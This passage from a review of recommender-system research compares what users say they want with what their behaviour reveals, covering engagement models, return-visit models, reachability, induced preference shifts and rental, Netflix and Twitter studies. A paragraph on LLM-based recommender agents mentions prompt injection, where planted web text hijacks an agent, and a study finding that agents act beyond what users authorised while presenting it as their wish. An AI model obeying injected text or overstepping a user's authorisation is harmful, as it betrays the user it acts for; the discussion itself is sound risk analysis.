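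Ekstrand and Willemsen respond to worries about building values into a system by arguing that every system embeds some, so the question is whose. That seems right. A feed tuned for engagement also favours one of the woman's selves, the tired one at eleven at night, without consulting her. But some ways of favouring a self are more acceptable than others. If a service puts documentaries first because she asked for them, tells her it is doing so and stops when she wants, it is carrying out her instructions. If it does the same because its designers think documentaries are good for people, it is paternalistic, even if she ends up grateful.

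These are hard to tell apart when the designers approve of the user's aim. A better test is a man who says he watches too many earnest documentaries and wants to learn to enjoy silly comedies. A company that would help the woman but not him is promoting its own idea of a good life.

Her request for documentaries also doesn't mean she has decided to hide all the clips. Her wish for something easy after a long day matters too, and she may judge it too harshly when she answers questions over breakfast.

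### Finding what one had not thought to ask for

Sometimes a person can't state an aim because the idea hasn't occurred to her. The BBC reporter Ellie House describes her own case in *How did Netflix know I was gay before I did?* (2023). At university, she had had one long-term boyfriend and considered herself straight. Netflix began recommending more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, such as *You Me Her*. Friends of a similar age with similar viewing histories had never heard of these series. Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic", and after a couple of months on TikTok she started seeing videos by bisexual creators. PinkNews' *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok 'knew journalist was bisexual before she did'* (2023) adds that she had never searched for LGBTQ+ content. A few months later, she realised she was bisexual.

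If these services had asked House what she wanted and kept strictly to her answer, they would have had little reason to show her any of this. Brown recognises that this is awkward for his own position. He wants people to have more control over their feeds so that they can follow their second-order desires, but he also thinks unrequested recommendations can help them discover those desires. Users with tighter control are likely to see fewer such recommendations.

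The case is less clear than Brown suggests. He writes that the playlists sparked House's reflection on her sexuality, but she calls her realisation "separate", and she may have reached it without them. The services also may not have detected anything. She downloaded her data from eight platforms and found no sign that any had tagged her sexuality, and Spotify told the BBC that its algorithms don't predict sexual orientation from listening. Greg Serapio-Garcia, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that habits such as how long someone watches without stopping might, across millions of users, predict an interest in queer content. That is plausible, but many straight viewers must get the same recommendations and have no reason to write about them. Still, even an atypical case is a problem for a service that relies only on what people say about themselves, because their behaviour may point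 to an interest they would have left out.

Brown proposes that systems keep comparing users with one another but let them see the comparisons. For example, a recommender might notify a user that she often engages with content popular among LGBTQ+ people and let her choose whether to see more of it.

This helps only if the explanation is accurate. Brown gives the invented example of Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. She notices that much of her feed is aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. In fact, the recommender showed her those posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. With an explanation that "users like you" meant people who live nearby, she might not have pulled away from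 her family.

Companies can't always give such an explanation, and Brown accepts that complex models are hard to explain. A company that labelled one of a model's groupings "the LGBTQ+ community" would be adding its own interpretation, which could be as mistaken as Farah's. The label could also be dangerous if other people saw it on the user's screen. Serapio-Garcia raised the risk to people in countries where homosexuality is illegal. One gay man told House that his recommendations gave him a beautiful sense of what a free life would be like, but also scared him.

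It seems wiser for the service to describe the programmes than the person. It could ask whether she would like more series about unconventional relationships, and leave her to work out what her interest in them means, if anything. Wording the question this way would also be less likely to lead her to a particular answer.

### Lists for exploring

A service can also offer things the user hasn't asked for. *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson, 2016) proposed recommenders whose main goal is to help people develop, explore and understand their own preferences. Alongside the usual list of likely favourites, such a system offers lists for exploration. One might contain films for which the model's predictions are least certain, and another films that divide viewers with otherwise similar tastes. Even if the woman hated a film that people like her disagree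 about, she would learn more about her taste from it than from another agreeable clip.

Stray and colleagues quote the proposal's aim, which is for people to feel that they have selected "the right path" rather than the easiest option. The designers widen the choice, but the lists don't tell users which path is right. Users decide that themselves, so the aim is less paternalistic than it may sound.

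There is little evidence that this works. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* (Wilkinson, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2017) described a plan for a test, as did a 2018 conference abstract with the same title. Knijnenburg's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two grants from the US National Science Foundation for the work, $175,000 for 2017 to 2019 and $546,000 for 2021 to May 2026. None of the journal articles or full conference papers it lists from 2017 to 2023 reports a finished test of the system.

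Other researchers completed a related study, *Reading news with a purpose* (2019), which evaluated an interface that showed news readers the profile a recommender had built from their reading. The researchers gave participants different goals, "Broaden Horizons" or "Discover the Unexplored", and found that the goals influenced what participants intended to read. The researchers supplied these goals, although *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), a survey of the field, calls them the participants' stated goals. The result therefore shows that a suggested goal can shift people's intentions, much as Slovic would expect, but not that people's own goals have the same effect or that anyone went on to read the articles.

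Some research supports simply offering people a wider range. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) reports a field experiment in which access to broad, interactive recommendations made users more engaged and satisfied, and gave them opportunities to leave their usual viewing habits. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a theoretical model in which a little randomness tends to leave users more satisfied in the long run because it helps them discover new tastes.

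### Agents that ask questions

A more ambitious idea is to replace the text box with a conversation. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) want agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to replace today's recommenders. They contrast revealed preferences with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. People often lack all three. For example, many users complain about the outrage they see online but engage with it anyway.

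The agent would keep a written account of the user's preferences, which she could inspect and correct, and a record of what it had already shown her. It would search a platform or the open web for new items, and a language model would rank them against the account and the record. Since the model can interpret the items directly, it wouldn't need data on what millions of other people had clicked. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and suggests that they could model people's values by talking with them.

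This would answer several of the objections to the text box. When the woman said she wanted long history documentaries, the agent could ask what had given her the idea, and whether she meant the medieval farming or the tanks. In November it could ask whether she still cared. Lazar and colleagues compare the process to onboarding a human assistant, who can act on an instruction straight away, whereas a feed takes months of scrolling to train. *You Today, Better Tomorrow* (2024) also recommends conversation to help people work out their aspirations, though it is a self-described provocation and reports no test.

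But a conversation only produces more statements, which don't meet Lazar and colleagues' definition of considered preferences. The woman's answers to an agent over breakfast, even with a patient listener and ten minutes to think, don't show what she would choose with full information and enough self-control, and she may not know that herself. A fluent agent could also influence her answer more than a one-line survey would, because it picks the questions, words the alternatives and writes the summary that she approves.

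Lazar and colleagues also claim that users could forbid the collection of behavioural data without making the rankings worse. They cite a study in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a long-established form of collaborative filtering. That is encouraging for privacy, but predicting what people already like is different from helping them to change. Without behavioural data, the agent couldn't detect that the woman abandons every film after forty minutes, or that someone like House keeps returning to a kind of story she has never mentioned. A log kept on the user's device would preserve this evidence without giving it to a platform.

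Lazar and colleagues raise several problems themselves. Users may find the conversations a burden, and the only remedy Lazar and colleagues offer is careful design. Only a small minority of users use existing controls, although Brown points out that this may not hold for more ambitious tools. No one had yet shown that language models could model one person's values stably over a long period, which an agent would have to do to support an aspiration. The agent's explanations might not match how it reached a recommendation. Text planted on a web page could also hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker would then have a detailed account of the user's hopes and control of an agent that could act for her. If everyone's agent browsed alone, people would see less of one another's tastes, so someone like Jane might never come across the enthusiasm that made her want to love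 symphonies. Lazar and colleagues consider none of these problems clearly fatal, and say the only decisive test is to build and evaluate full systems.

Stated goals are harder to use when they are vague. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) shows one way to turn a conversation into a recommendation. The researchers gave a model the transcript and an article and asked it to estimate the probability that the user would be interested, making its best guess if it was uncertain. A guess of 0.7 doesn't show whether the user had discussed the subject at length or never mentioned it.

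*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models available systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they don't. An agent built on such a model may do things the user never authorised and present them as what she wanted. This risk is especially high for a user pursuing an aspiration, because her instructions will often leave the next step open. She needs an agent that can recognise when it is guessing and ask her what she wants.

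## Mathematical models of what behaviour reveals about goals

Companies can't question every user every day, so their logs will always hold far more clicks than answers. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to work out mathematically how much a company could learn about people's goals from their behaviour. Philosophers have argued that one action can come from several desires, but their arguments don't establish how much harm this ambiguity does or which extra evidence would remove it. Researchers can answer both questions more exactly with a mathematical model, although only for the simplified users it describes.

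### Two feeds with the same session length

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. Like the host, the company in the paper's model sees only what people do. It wants only to make its users happy, so nothing that goes wrong in the model is due to greed.

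Each user in the model has an impulsive system and a reflective system, and sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, she goes straight on to the next without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay, taking into account that she may get hooked again. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

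- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective system still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system.

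The reflective system wants 1/(1−q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. After that she stays only as long as items keep hooking her, which adds p/(1−p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. So, for a user who opens the app:

items per session = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net value per session = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

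Suppose the woman could have a feed of either short history films or celebrity clips. Each item is worth 3 to her while she still wants it, and the time it takes her is worth 1. The clips satisfy her sooner but are harder to stop watching.

| | History films | Celebrity clips |
|---|---|---|
| Span, q | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items she wants | 8 | 5 |
| Items she watches after she has had enough | 1 | 4 |
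| Session length | 9 | 9 |
| Net value | (8 × 2) − 1 = 15 | (5 × 2) − 4 = 6 |

A company that measured only session length would rate the two feeds equally, although the history films are worth two and a half times as much to her.

The company may then make matters worse by trying to improve the clips. Say it raises their moreishness from 0.8 to 0.9 and keeps everything else the same. Her sessions grow from 9 items to 14, and their value to her falls from 6 to 1. At a moreishness of about 0.91, she watches 15 items and their net value to her is zero. Above that level, she stops using the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that if moreishness is the only thing a company can vary, the setting that produces the longest sessions always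 leaves the user with a net value of zero.

Companies can usually vary more than that, and the other results are less bleak. If nothing is moreish and all items are equally valuable, longer sessions mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a company can still do nearly as well as possible by maximising engagement if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. If the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span but less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

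Making the feed more moreish can help the user up to a point, but harm her beyond it. This can happen when a clip is harder to stop watching partly because it is more fun, including for her reflective system.

### Data that would separate them

The company cannot tell the two feeds apart because it knows only how long a session lasted. Kleinberg and colleagues chose this measure for simplicity and describe several kinds of extra data that could help distinguish the feeds.

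The most direct method is to ask people how much they meant to watch. In the example, the woman would say she meant to watch eight history films or five clips, and a company that knew she had watched nine could work out how moreish each feed is. The company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing.

A company could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Once sessions are sufficiently long, their value rises with length if the span is greater than the moreishness, and falls if the moreishness is greater. But the clips in the example have equal span and moreishness, and each is worth more than twice her time, so the value of a session rises by 0.5 with every extra clip. The company would find that longer sessions were better and might miss the four clips she didn't want. To notice the problem,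 it would have to compare the amount of satisfaction across the two feeds.

Behaviour can provide some useful evidence. If a company inserts a suggested break and many people leave at once, the feed was probably moreish, since a break gives the reflective system a chance to act. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. A change that lengthens sessions but reduces the number of people who visit is also suspicious. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that designers can draw these conclusions only if they already have some idea of how a break or autoplay affects people, which they can't get from the data alone.

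In an extension of the model, the user chooses from several thumbnails, and the impulsive system takes over if any of them appeals to it. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, five thumbnails give it a 67% chance of taking over and ten give it an 89% chance. More thumbnails also give the reflective system better options, so the best number for the user depends on the content. The number that maximises viewing tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found a case where it was lower.

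In the model, therefore, session length can't show what people want if some content is moreish. Other behaviour still might, given the right assumptions about psychology.

The model describes someone with an ideal preference better than someone with an aspiration. The woman's reflective system already values history films at 3, and she can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to her, while an aspirant can't reliably do either. The model also leaves out habit formation, so viewing doesn't change p, q or v̄. It can explain why she watches more clips than she wants, but not how she might come to enjoy documentaries.

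### Working back to a state of mind

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond feeds. One of its examples is a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats to learn her preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. If she eats biscuits whenever they are there, the pantry will order more, even if she would rather it didn't.

An inversion problem arises when someone's real goal depends on a mental state that behavioural data doesn't directly measure. A designer has to "invert" the behaviour, or work back from what a person did to the state of mind that produced it. *The Inversion Problem* gives the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. The algorithm learns to predict the diagnoses that radiologists make in the moment, but a hospital wants their considered judgement. Experts get tired and make systematic errors, and an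 algorithm that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would reproduce those errors.

Anyone who knows a feed's span and moreishness can calculate how long a session will last. Inversion is difficult because many combinations of span and moreishness give the same length, so the company can't calculate the two values just from knowing that a session lasted nine items. To narrow down the combinations, it needs a different kind of observation, or an assumption about how people behave when they have had enough.

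Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the problem isn't technological, because modern algorithms are accurate but fail to reflect people's preferences when psychological biases affect the decisions they learn from. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent, more immediate and more consistent from one person to the next. If so, a company that rewards its models for predictive accuracy will tend to get models of impulse. This mechanism is plausible, but Lerman infers it from other people's findings and doesn't measure the size of its effect.

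Even a company that solved the inversion problem would learn only what is in a person's mind now. That might include the woman's wish to enjoy documentaries, but not a taste for them that she hasn't acquired yet.

### Whether coming back is a sign of value

Every company already logs another possible source of evidence, which is when people return to its service. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) suggests using these return times instead of what people do while they are there. The idea is that a session of empty but gripping content may bring someone back within hours, but only a worthwhile session keeps influencing her return long afterwards.

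They express this as a Hawkes process, a kind of model that seismologists also use for earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Here the events are visits. At any time t, the rate at which a user returns is:

rate = μ + the sum, over past visits, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

In this formula, μ is a constant background rate and s is the time since the past visit. The α terms give the average number of further visits that a session triggers directly, with α₁ for its impulsive pull and α₂ for its value. The β terms set how fast each effect fades, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulsive pull fades faster. Both α₁ and α₂ depend on the session's content and on the user, whom the model represents with one list of numbers for what she finds moreish and another for what she finds valuable.

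Suppose that a session of clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a session of documentaries has the reverse, so each triggers half a visit on average. With the decay rates of 4 and 1 that Agarwal and colleagues use in their experiments, and time measured in days, the clips raise the woman's rate of return by 1.7 visits a day immediately after the session and the documentaries raise it by 0.8. Two days later, the clips raise it by about 0.014 and the documentaries by about 0.054, nearly four times as much. A company could therefore tell the sessions apart by the timing of the visits that follow, but not by their average number.

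Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values for the α and β terms in their model fits a given pattern of returns, and that standard statistical estimation finds it given enough data. In experiments on simulated users, recommending by estimated value gave them much more of what the model counts as value than recommending by engagement did.

Real companies would struggle to meet the conditions. What a user sees in a session must not depend on the timing of her earlier visits, whereas real feeds update in response to each visit. She must also have seen content varied enough to reveal her response to every feature the model uses, so a feed that has narrowed to celebrity clips provides poor data about documentaries. Collecting enough data would also be slow, since each sample in the simulations was a run of 1,000 sessions, or more than three months of use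 for someone who opens the app ten times a day. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a company could pool the data of people who behave very similarly, but this brings back the problem of treating a person as typical of her group.

The larger question is whether the slowly fading part is really value. The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one is utility, but habits can also last. If the woman opens the app on the train every morning out of habit, whatever she saw the day before, the model can attribute those visits to the background rate. But if a month of clips strengthens the habit, which then keeps bringing her back for weeks, the model will count the clips as valuable. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour.

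The opposite mistake is also possible, because a user's absence can be misread as a sign that the content had little value. A good documentary about the Thirty Years' War might satisfy the woman for a fortnight, or send her to a library. A video on fixing a dripping tap may be very useful and still give the viewer no reason to return. Someone pursuing an aspiration may stay away because the last film was hard work, even if she is glad she watched it.

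Return visits probably do contain information that session length lacks, since people can abandon a service they regret using. But in the platform comparisons Cunningham reported, engagement-ranked feeds also made people more likely to keep using a service for much longer. If long-term return were a reliable sign of value, those results would largely vindicate the feeds that critics complain about. To find out whether people keep returning out of habit or because they value the service, a company needs evidence from outside the visit log, such as whether daily users choose to limit their own use.

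### What a user can make appear

The models so far concern what a company can infer. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) examines what a user can do to change what the system recommends. An item is "reachable" for her if she can change her ratings in a way that would make the system recommend it. Her "recourse" is the share of unseen items that she can reach. An item is "available" if at least one user can reach it.

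The analysis applies to matrix factorisation, which gives each film and each user a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like a film, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and adds up the results. It calculates a film's numbers from everybody's ratings and a user's numbers from her own.

Suppose that a service uses two numbers, one for celebrity glamour and one for history. The woman has rated only celebrity clips, each of which has numbers (1, 0). She can rate them from −2 to +2, and she can change her ratings whenever she likes. There are three things she hasn't seen: an awards show at (1, 0), a bleak prison drama at (−1, 0) and a history documentary at (0, 1). If we leave out a small correction that real systems make, her own numbers are her average rating of the clips, followed by a zero. The predictions are then:

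| Her rating of the clips | Awards show | Prison drama | History documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If she rejects the clips completely, the service will recommend the prison drama. However she rates clips, the documentary can at best tie with everything else, because clips contain no information about her taste for history.

If the service now shows her one short history film, also at (0, 1), and she rates it +2 and changes her rating of the clips to 0, the documentary scores 2 and the other items score 0. Her behaviour could not have any effect until she had something of the new kind to react to. Dean and colleagues prove more generally that if every item is available, a user can reach all of them if she can set ratings for sufficiently different items, at least one for each number in the list. Their proof assumes that she can give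 ratings of any size.

An item may also be unreachable for every user. A gentle introduction to history, placed at (0, 0.5), would be an example. The full documentary scores higher for anyone with a taste for history, and either the awards show or the prison drama scores at least as high for everyone else. The gentle film therefore never outscores all the others, though it may be what a beginner needs. Dean and colleagues show that when a system of this kind recommends one item at a time, it can only recommend items at the outer corners of the space, and the gentle film lies inside those corners.

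They tested the idea on MovieLens, a public collection of 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 people. With 16 numbers per film, only about 60% of the films passed their test of availability for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The test is conservative, so some of the films that failed may have been reachable. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings, although some were as popular as films that passed.

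Larger models made more films available in principle, but users needed longer histories to benefit, and those with short histories could reach more films in smaller models. Dean and colleagues also found that users could reach slightly more films by rating five random new films than by rating the five new films the system expected them to like best.

This approach needs access to the model and a list of the actions open to the woman, but no theory of what she wants or which of her selves is the better one. However, it shows only what is possible. She might have to give absurd ratings to reach the documentary, which few people would think to do. The exact results also cover only one round of recommendations from fairly simple models, though an auditor can estimate reachability in a more complex system by trying many possible histories. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), on a recommender that people steer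 in ordinary language, cites later work that extends reachability to systems with an element of chance.

A user can search for the documentary by name. But someone trying to acquire a taste often doesn't know what to search for, so it matters more that her reactions can change what the system offers.

### Tastes that take years to form

Suggesting a documentary once may not be enough. *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (Samsun Knight, *Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026) presents the theoretical model that Dolan reported on, in which a little randomness helps people discover new tastes.

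Economists have long treated taste as something people build up by consuming, so that more exposure always means more enjoyment. In Knight's model, from *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, enjoyment first rises with familiarity and then falls, as it does with an overplayed song. A curator chooses what people encounter and tries to maximise engagement, but low engagement may mean either that something is bad or that people haven't had enough of it yet.

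Knight identifies two ways for the curator to go wrong, one of which is short-sightedness. Suppose the woman's enjoyment of a clip is 6 out of 10. She watches one documentary a month. The first gets a 3, and each later one gets a point more than the last until she reaches 9, where her enjoyment stays for a couple of years before she begins to tire of them. A three-month trial gives an average of 4, so the company goes back to clips. A two-year trial would have given an average of just over 8. The company predicted her enjoyment in the first three months correctly but stopped the trial too soon. Knight notes that platforms generally run their experiments for weeks or months, while tastes in a genre develop over years or decades.

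The other mistake is to treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality, ignoring how past recommendations helped to produce it. A curator that does this can settle into what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. Its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving in the same way, so it never gets evidence that anything is wrong. Dolan reports that its rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. It may also alternate between a good item, shown until people are sick of it, and a bad item, shown just often enough to confirm that it is bad. It then never collects the data that would show people enjoying the good item again after a rest.

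Errors can therefore help, because a curator that makes some mistakes will occasionally show people unfamiliar things and give them a break from their favourites. In Knight's model, long-run welfare rises with a moderate amount of error and falls again when there is too much.

The result depends on the familiarity curve, and Knight used only equations and simulations of 1,000 trials each, with no real listeners. His main illustration is hip-hop, which he thinks a modern algorithm would have dropped in 1978 because early listeners found it strange. We can't check that, and he also says that black radio kept hip-hop at a distance for years, so the human gatekeepers of the time did badly too.

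Some evidence fits the model's starting point. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports an experiment in which users in every group were more likely to click on articles that repeated familiar material and covered a narrower range. A company would see this pattern whether people needed time to get used to unfamiliar content or simply disliked it.

Other evidence complicates the idea that accuracy narrows what people consume. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations moved viewing from a few enormous hits towards a larger number of moderately popular titles, and overall engagement rose. The paper's explanation is that a better system can learn more about a person from limited data, so it relies less on what is popular with everybody. This counts against the simplest fear, that everyone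 will end up watching the same things, but it doesn't test Knight's claim. The woman's viewing could move from one famous celebrity series to twenty obscure ones without her taste changing.

To use the model, a company would need to know how different people's enjoyment of a genre changes with exposure over several years. It would have to vary exposure deliberately and wait for the results, as in the imagined trial of short and long films. Knight recommends longer evaluations, more exploration than looks worthwhile in a short test, and systems that track how familiar past recommendations have made people with a style.

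Random errors are an inefficient way to help someone with an aspiration. They are as likely to bring the woman accordion music as history, and may not bring the same thing often enough for her to get used to it. If she has said what she is trying to enjoy, the company can explore in that direction and continue despite early low scores.

### Recommenders that change the preferences they measure

Knight's curator is supposed to make people happier in the long run, and it may do this by giving them tastes they never asked for. Once a recommender can change preferences, a company can satisfy people by shaping their tastes to fit what it offers, as well as by finding things they already like.

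*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) gives a simple mathematical model of a reader whose opinions can change and a news service designed to get as many clicks as possible. On a question with two sides, the service shows the side whose articles have had the higher click rate so far with probability 1 − ε, and the other side with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, nine articles in ten will take the side that is ahead. The service is meant to follow the reader's interests as they change, but the articles it selects may also change those interests.

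Early accidents can matter a lot in loops like this. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by how many people had already downloaded them. Songs that got ahead early became more visible, so they gained even more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the experiment, and its quality, measured by how it did in a control group, was a poor guide to how popular it became. The experiment shows that a ranking can change what people choose, but it doesn't show that their tastes changed. Lerman argues that researchers need to measure behaviour, preferences and values separately, partly because exposure to algorithms may reshape people's values.

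A recommender that plans ahead has a stronger incentive to change people's tastes. Suppose the woman plays half of the clips and half of the documentaries that a service offers her. A month of nothing but clips would raise her chance of playing a clip to 70%, while a month of documentaries would raise her chance of playing a documentary to 60%. A system that maximises tonight's plays does equally well by offering either. A system that maximises plays over the whole year will offer only clips in the first month, even if nobody at the company intends to change her tastes, because she will then be more likely to play what it offers.

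Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell addressed this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They propose that before releasing a recommender, designers should estimate how it would change users' preferences, judge whether those changes are acceptable, and train the system to avoid any that aren't. To estimate the changes, they train a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. They then compare the predicted changes with a set of "safe shifts", such as those that would occur without the system's interference. In their simulations, a recommender penalised for causing shifts outside this set could avoid manipulating users and still attract engagement.

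The estimate has the same difficulties as the earlier models. A company never observes preferences directly, so before it can measure how they have changed, it has to infer them from behaviour using an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks. It also needs records from recommenders different enough to show how people respond to each. And it is hard to say how the woman's taste would develop without interference, because everything she watches reaches her in an order somebody chose.

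An aspiration makes the judgement harder still. Left alone, the woman would probably go on watching clips, so a rule that treats her undisturbed development as safe would penalise a service for helping her to love documentaries, even though she asked for that help. The designers could widen the region to include changes that users request, but they would then have to decide which requests to trust. Carroll and his co-authors' method can help a company predict how a feed will change a user's preferences, but the company still has to find out from the user whether they want that change.

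## Surveys and usage records on the gap between what people say and do

Asking users what they want is worthwhile only if their answers differ from what a company can already learn from its logs. Researchers have found such differences in film rentals, on Twitter and in interviews, but they disagree about what to conclude. Some of the evidence that critics use against engagement metrics has also persuaded companies to trust behavioural data more.

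### Worthy films that stay on the shelf

In 2006 Quickflix, an Australian company, rented out DVDs by post. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. Each customer kept an ordered list of films she wanted, and when she returned a disc, Quickflix sent her the next available film on it. She therefore chose each film twice, first when she added it to the list and again when she decided which disc to watch.

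Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 of these customers over four months to compare "should" films, whose benefits are mostly long-term, with "want" films, which are mostly fun at the time. They paid 145 American volunteers to rate a sample of films on both scales, then used genre, age and other features to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the Quickflix database. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, had the strongest "should" score, and a violent science-fiction horror film had the weakest.

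Customers kept the worthy films slightly longer. They kept films for 12 days on average, and the same customer kept one film about 2% longer than another if it scored a standard deviation closer to "should". Even between *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator*, the predicted difference was only a day and a half.

Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the worthier of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less worthy. The true difference may be larger, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived and so could not have reversed the order.

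The rental records contain two revealed preferences that sometimes conflict, one in the films people listed and one in the films they watched. Listing a film was also behaviour, and the disc took up one of three places, which is a reason to treat the list as more than a record of what people like to think they will watch. A company that logged only viewing would miss the preference in the list. Milkman and colleagues attribute the pattern to present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is pleasant now.

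The study can't show that any particular customer felt they ought to watch a film, because the scores came from strangers. A retired soldier, for example, might have rented *Kokoda Frontline* purely for fun. Quickflix recorded when customers returned discs, but not whether anyone had watched them.

### Why Netflix gave up its stars

Netflix saw a similar pattern in its own data. In March 2017, Variety reported a briefing by Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product. Netflix had once relied entirely on star ratings to personalise its service, and at one point had more than 10 billion of them. But users gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, then watched the silly films more often. Yellin said that the company had made ratings less important because behaviour was the more important signal. According to Lambrechts, in *Netflix's new rating system is here*, he gave the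 example of a user who rates a documentary about unrest in Ukraine five stars and the latest Adam Sandler film three, but would watch the Sandler film ten times more frequently.

Netflix's public announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, gave another reason for replacing the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Many members were confused about what the stars did. On shopping sites, a star rating goes into a public average that helps other customers, but Netflix used each member's ratings to choose that member's recommendations. In tests, thumbs brought in 200% more ratings than stars. Quartz's *Netflix doesn’t care whether you think the film is good* described the change as a move from asking members whether a film was good to asking whether they liked it.

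That distinction weakens Yellin's argument. A woman who gives the Ukraine documentary five stars and watches Adam Sandler on most evenings isn't contradicting herself, since she may think the documentary is the better film and still prefer something silly after work. Her rating doesn't record what she would like to watch or how often. The number of viewings also doesn't show how much she valued each one, and she might value one evening with the documentary more than several with Sandler. Yellin's "ten times" was also a rhetorical example, and neither report of his remarks gives a figure for how much more people watched the films they rated lower.

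The 200% increase shows that people press a simpler button more often, but not that thumbs predict enjoyment better than stars did or that members liked their recommendations more afterwards.

Netflix also continued to ask members for their opinions. Frankel's *Netflix Adds Double Thumbs-Up to Content Recommendation Game* reports that the company went on using the old star ratings and later added a double thumbs-up because users had complained in surveys that one thumb couldn't express how they felt. In a post on its recommendation methods, Netflix (2024) says that some members finish a show without rating it, which leaves the company unsure how much they enjoyed it, so it predicts the missing feedback. This suggests that Netflix doesn't consider viewing alone enough to show enjoyment.

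### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Star ratings and viewing measure different things, so a fairer test would ask people whether they want to see what a feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

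Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The possible answers were "no", "indifferent" and "yes", so this difference is equivalent to at most six in every hundred answers moving up one step. For political tweets, users preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed did little to show people more of what they said they wanted, yet Twitter's own experiments had found that they spent more time on the service with it.

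The tweets it selected were also angrier, more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and people felt worse about their opponents after reading them. People reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also slightly more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each user by sorting the same twenty or so tweets according to the user's answers and keeping the top ten, breaking ties at random. These feeds contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feeds, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People had asked for fewer attacks on their own side, but granting this may leave them with a more one-sided feed.

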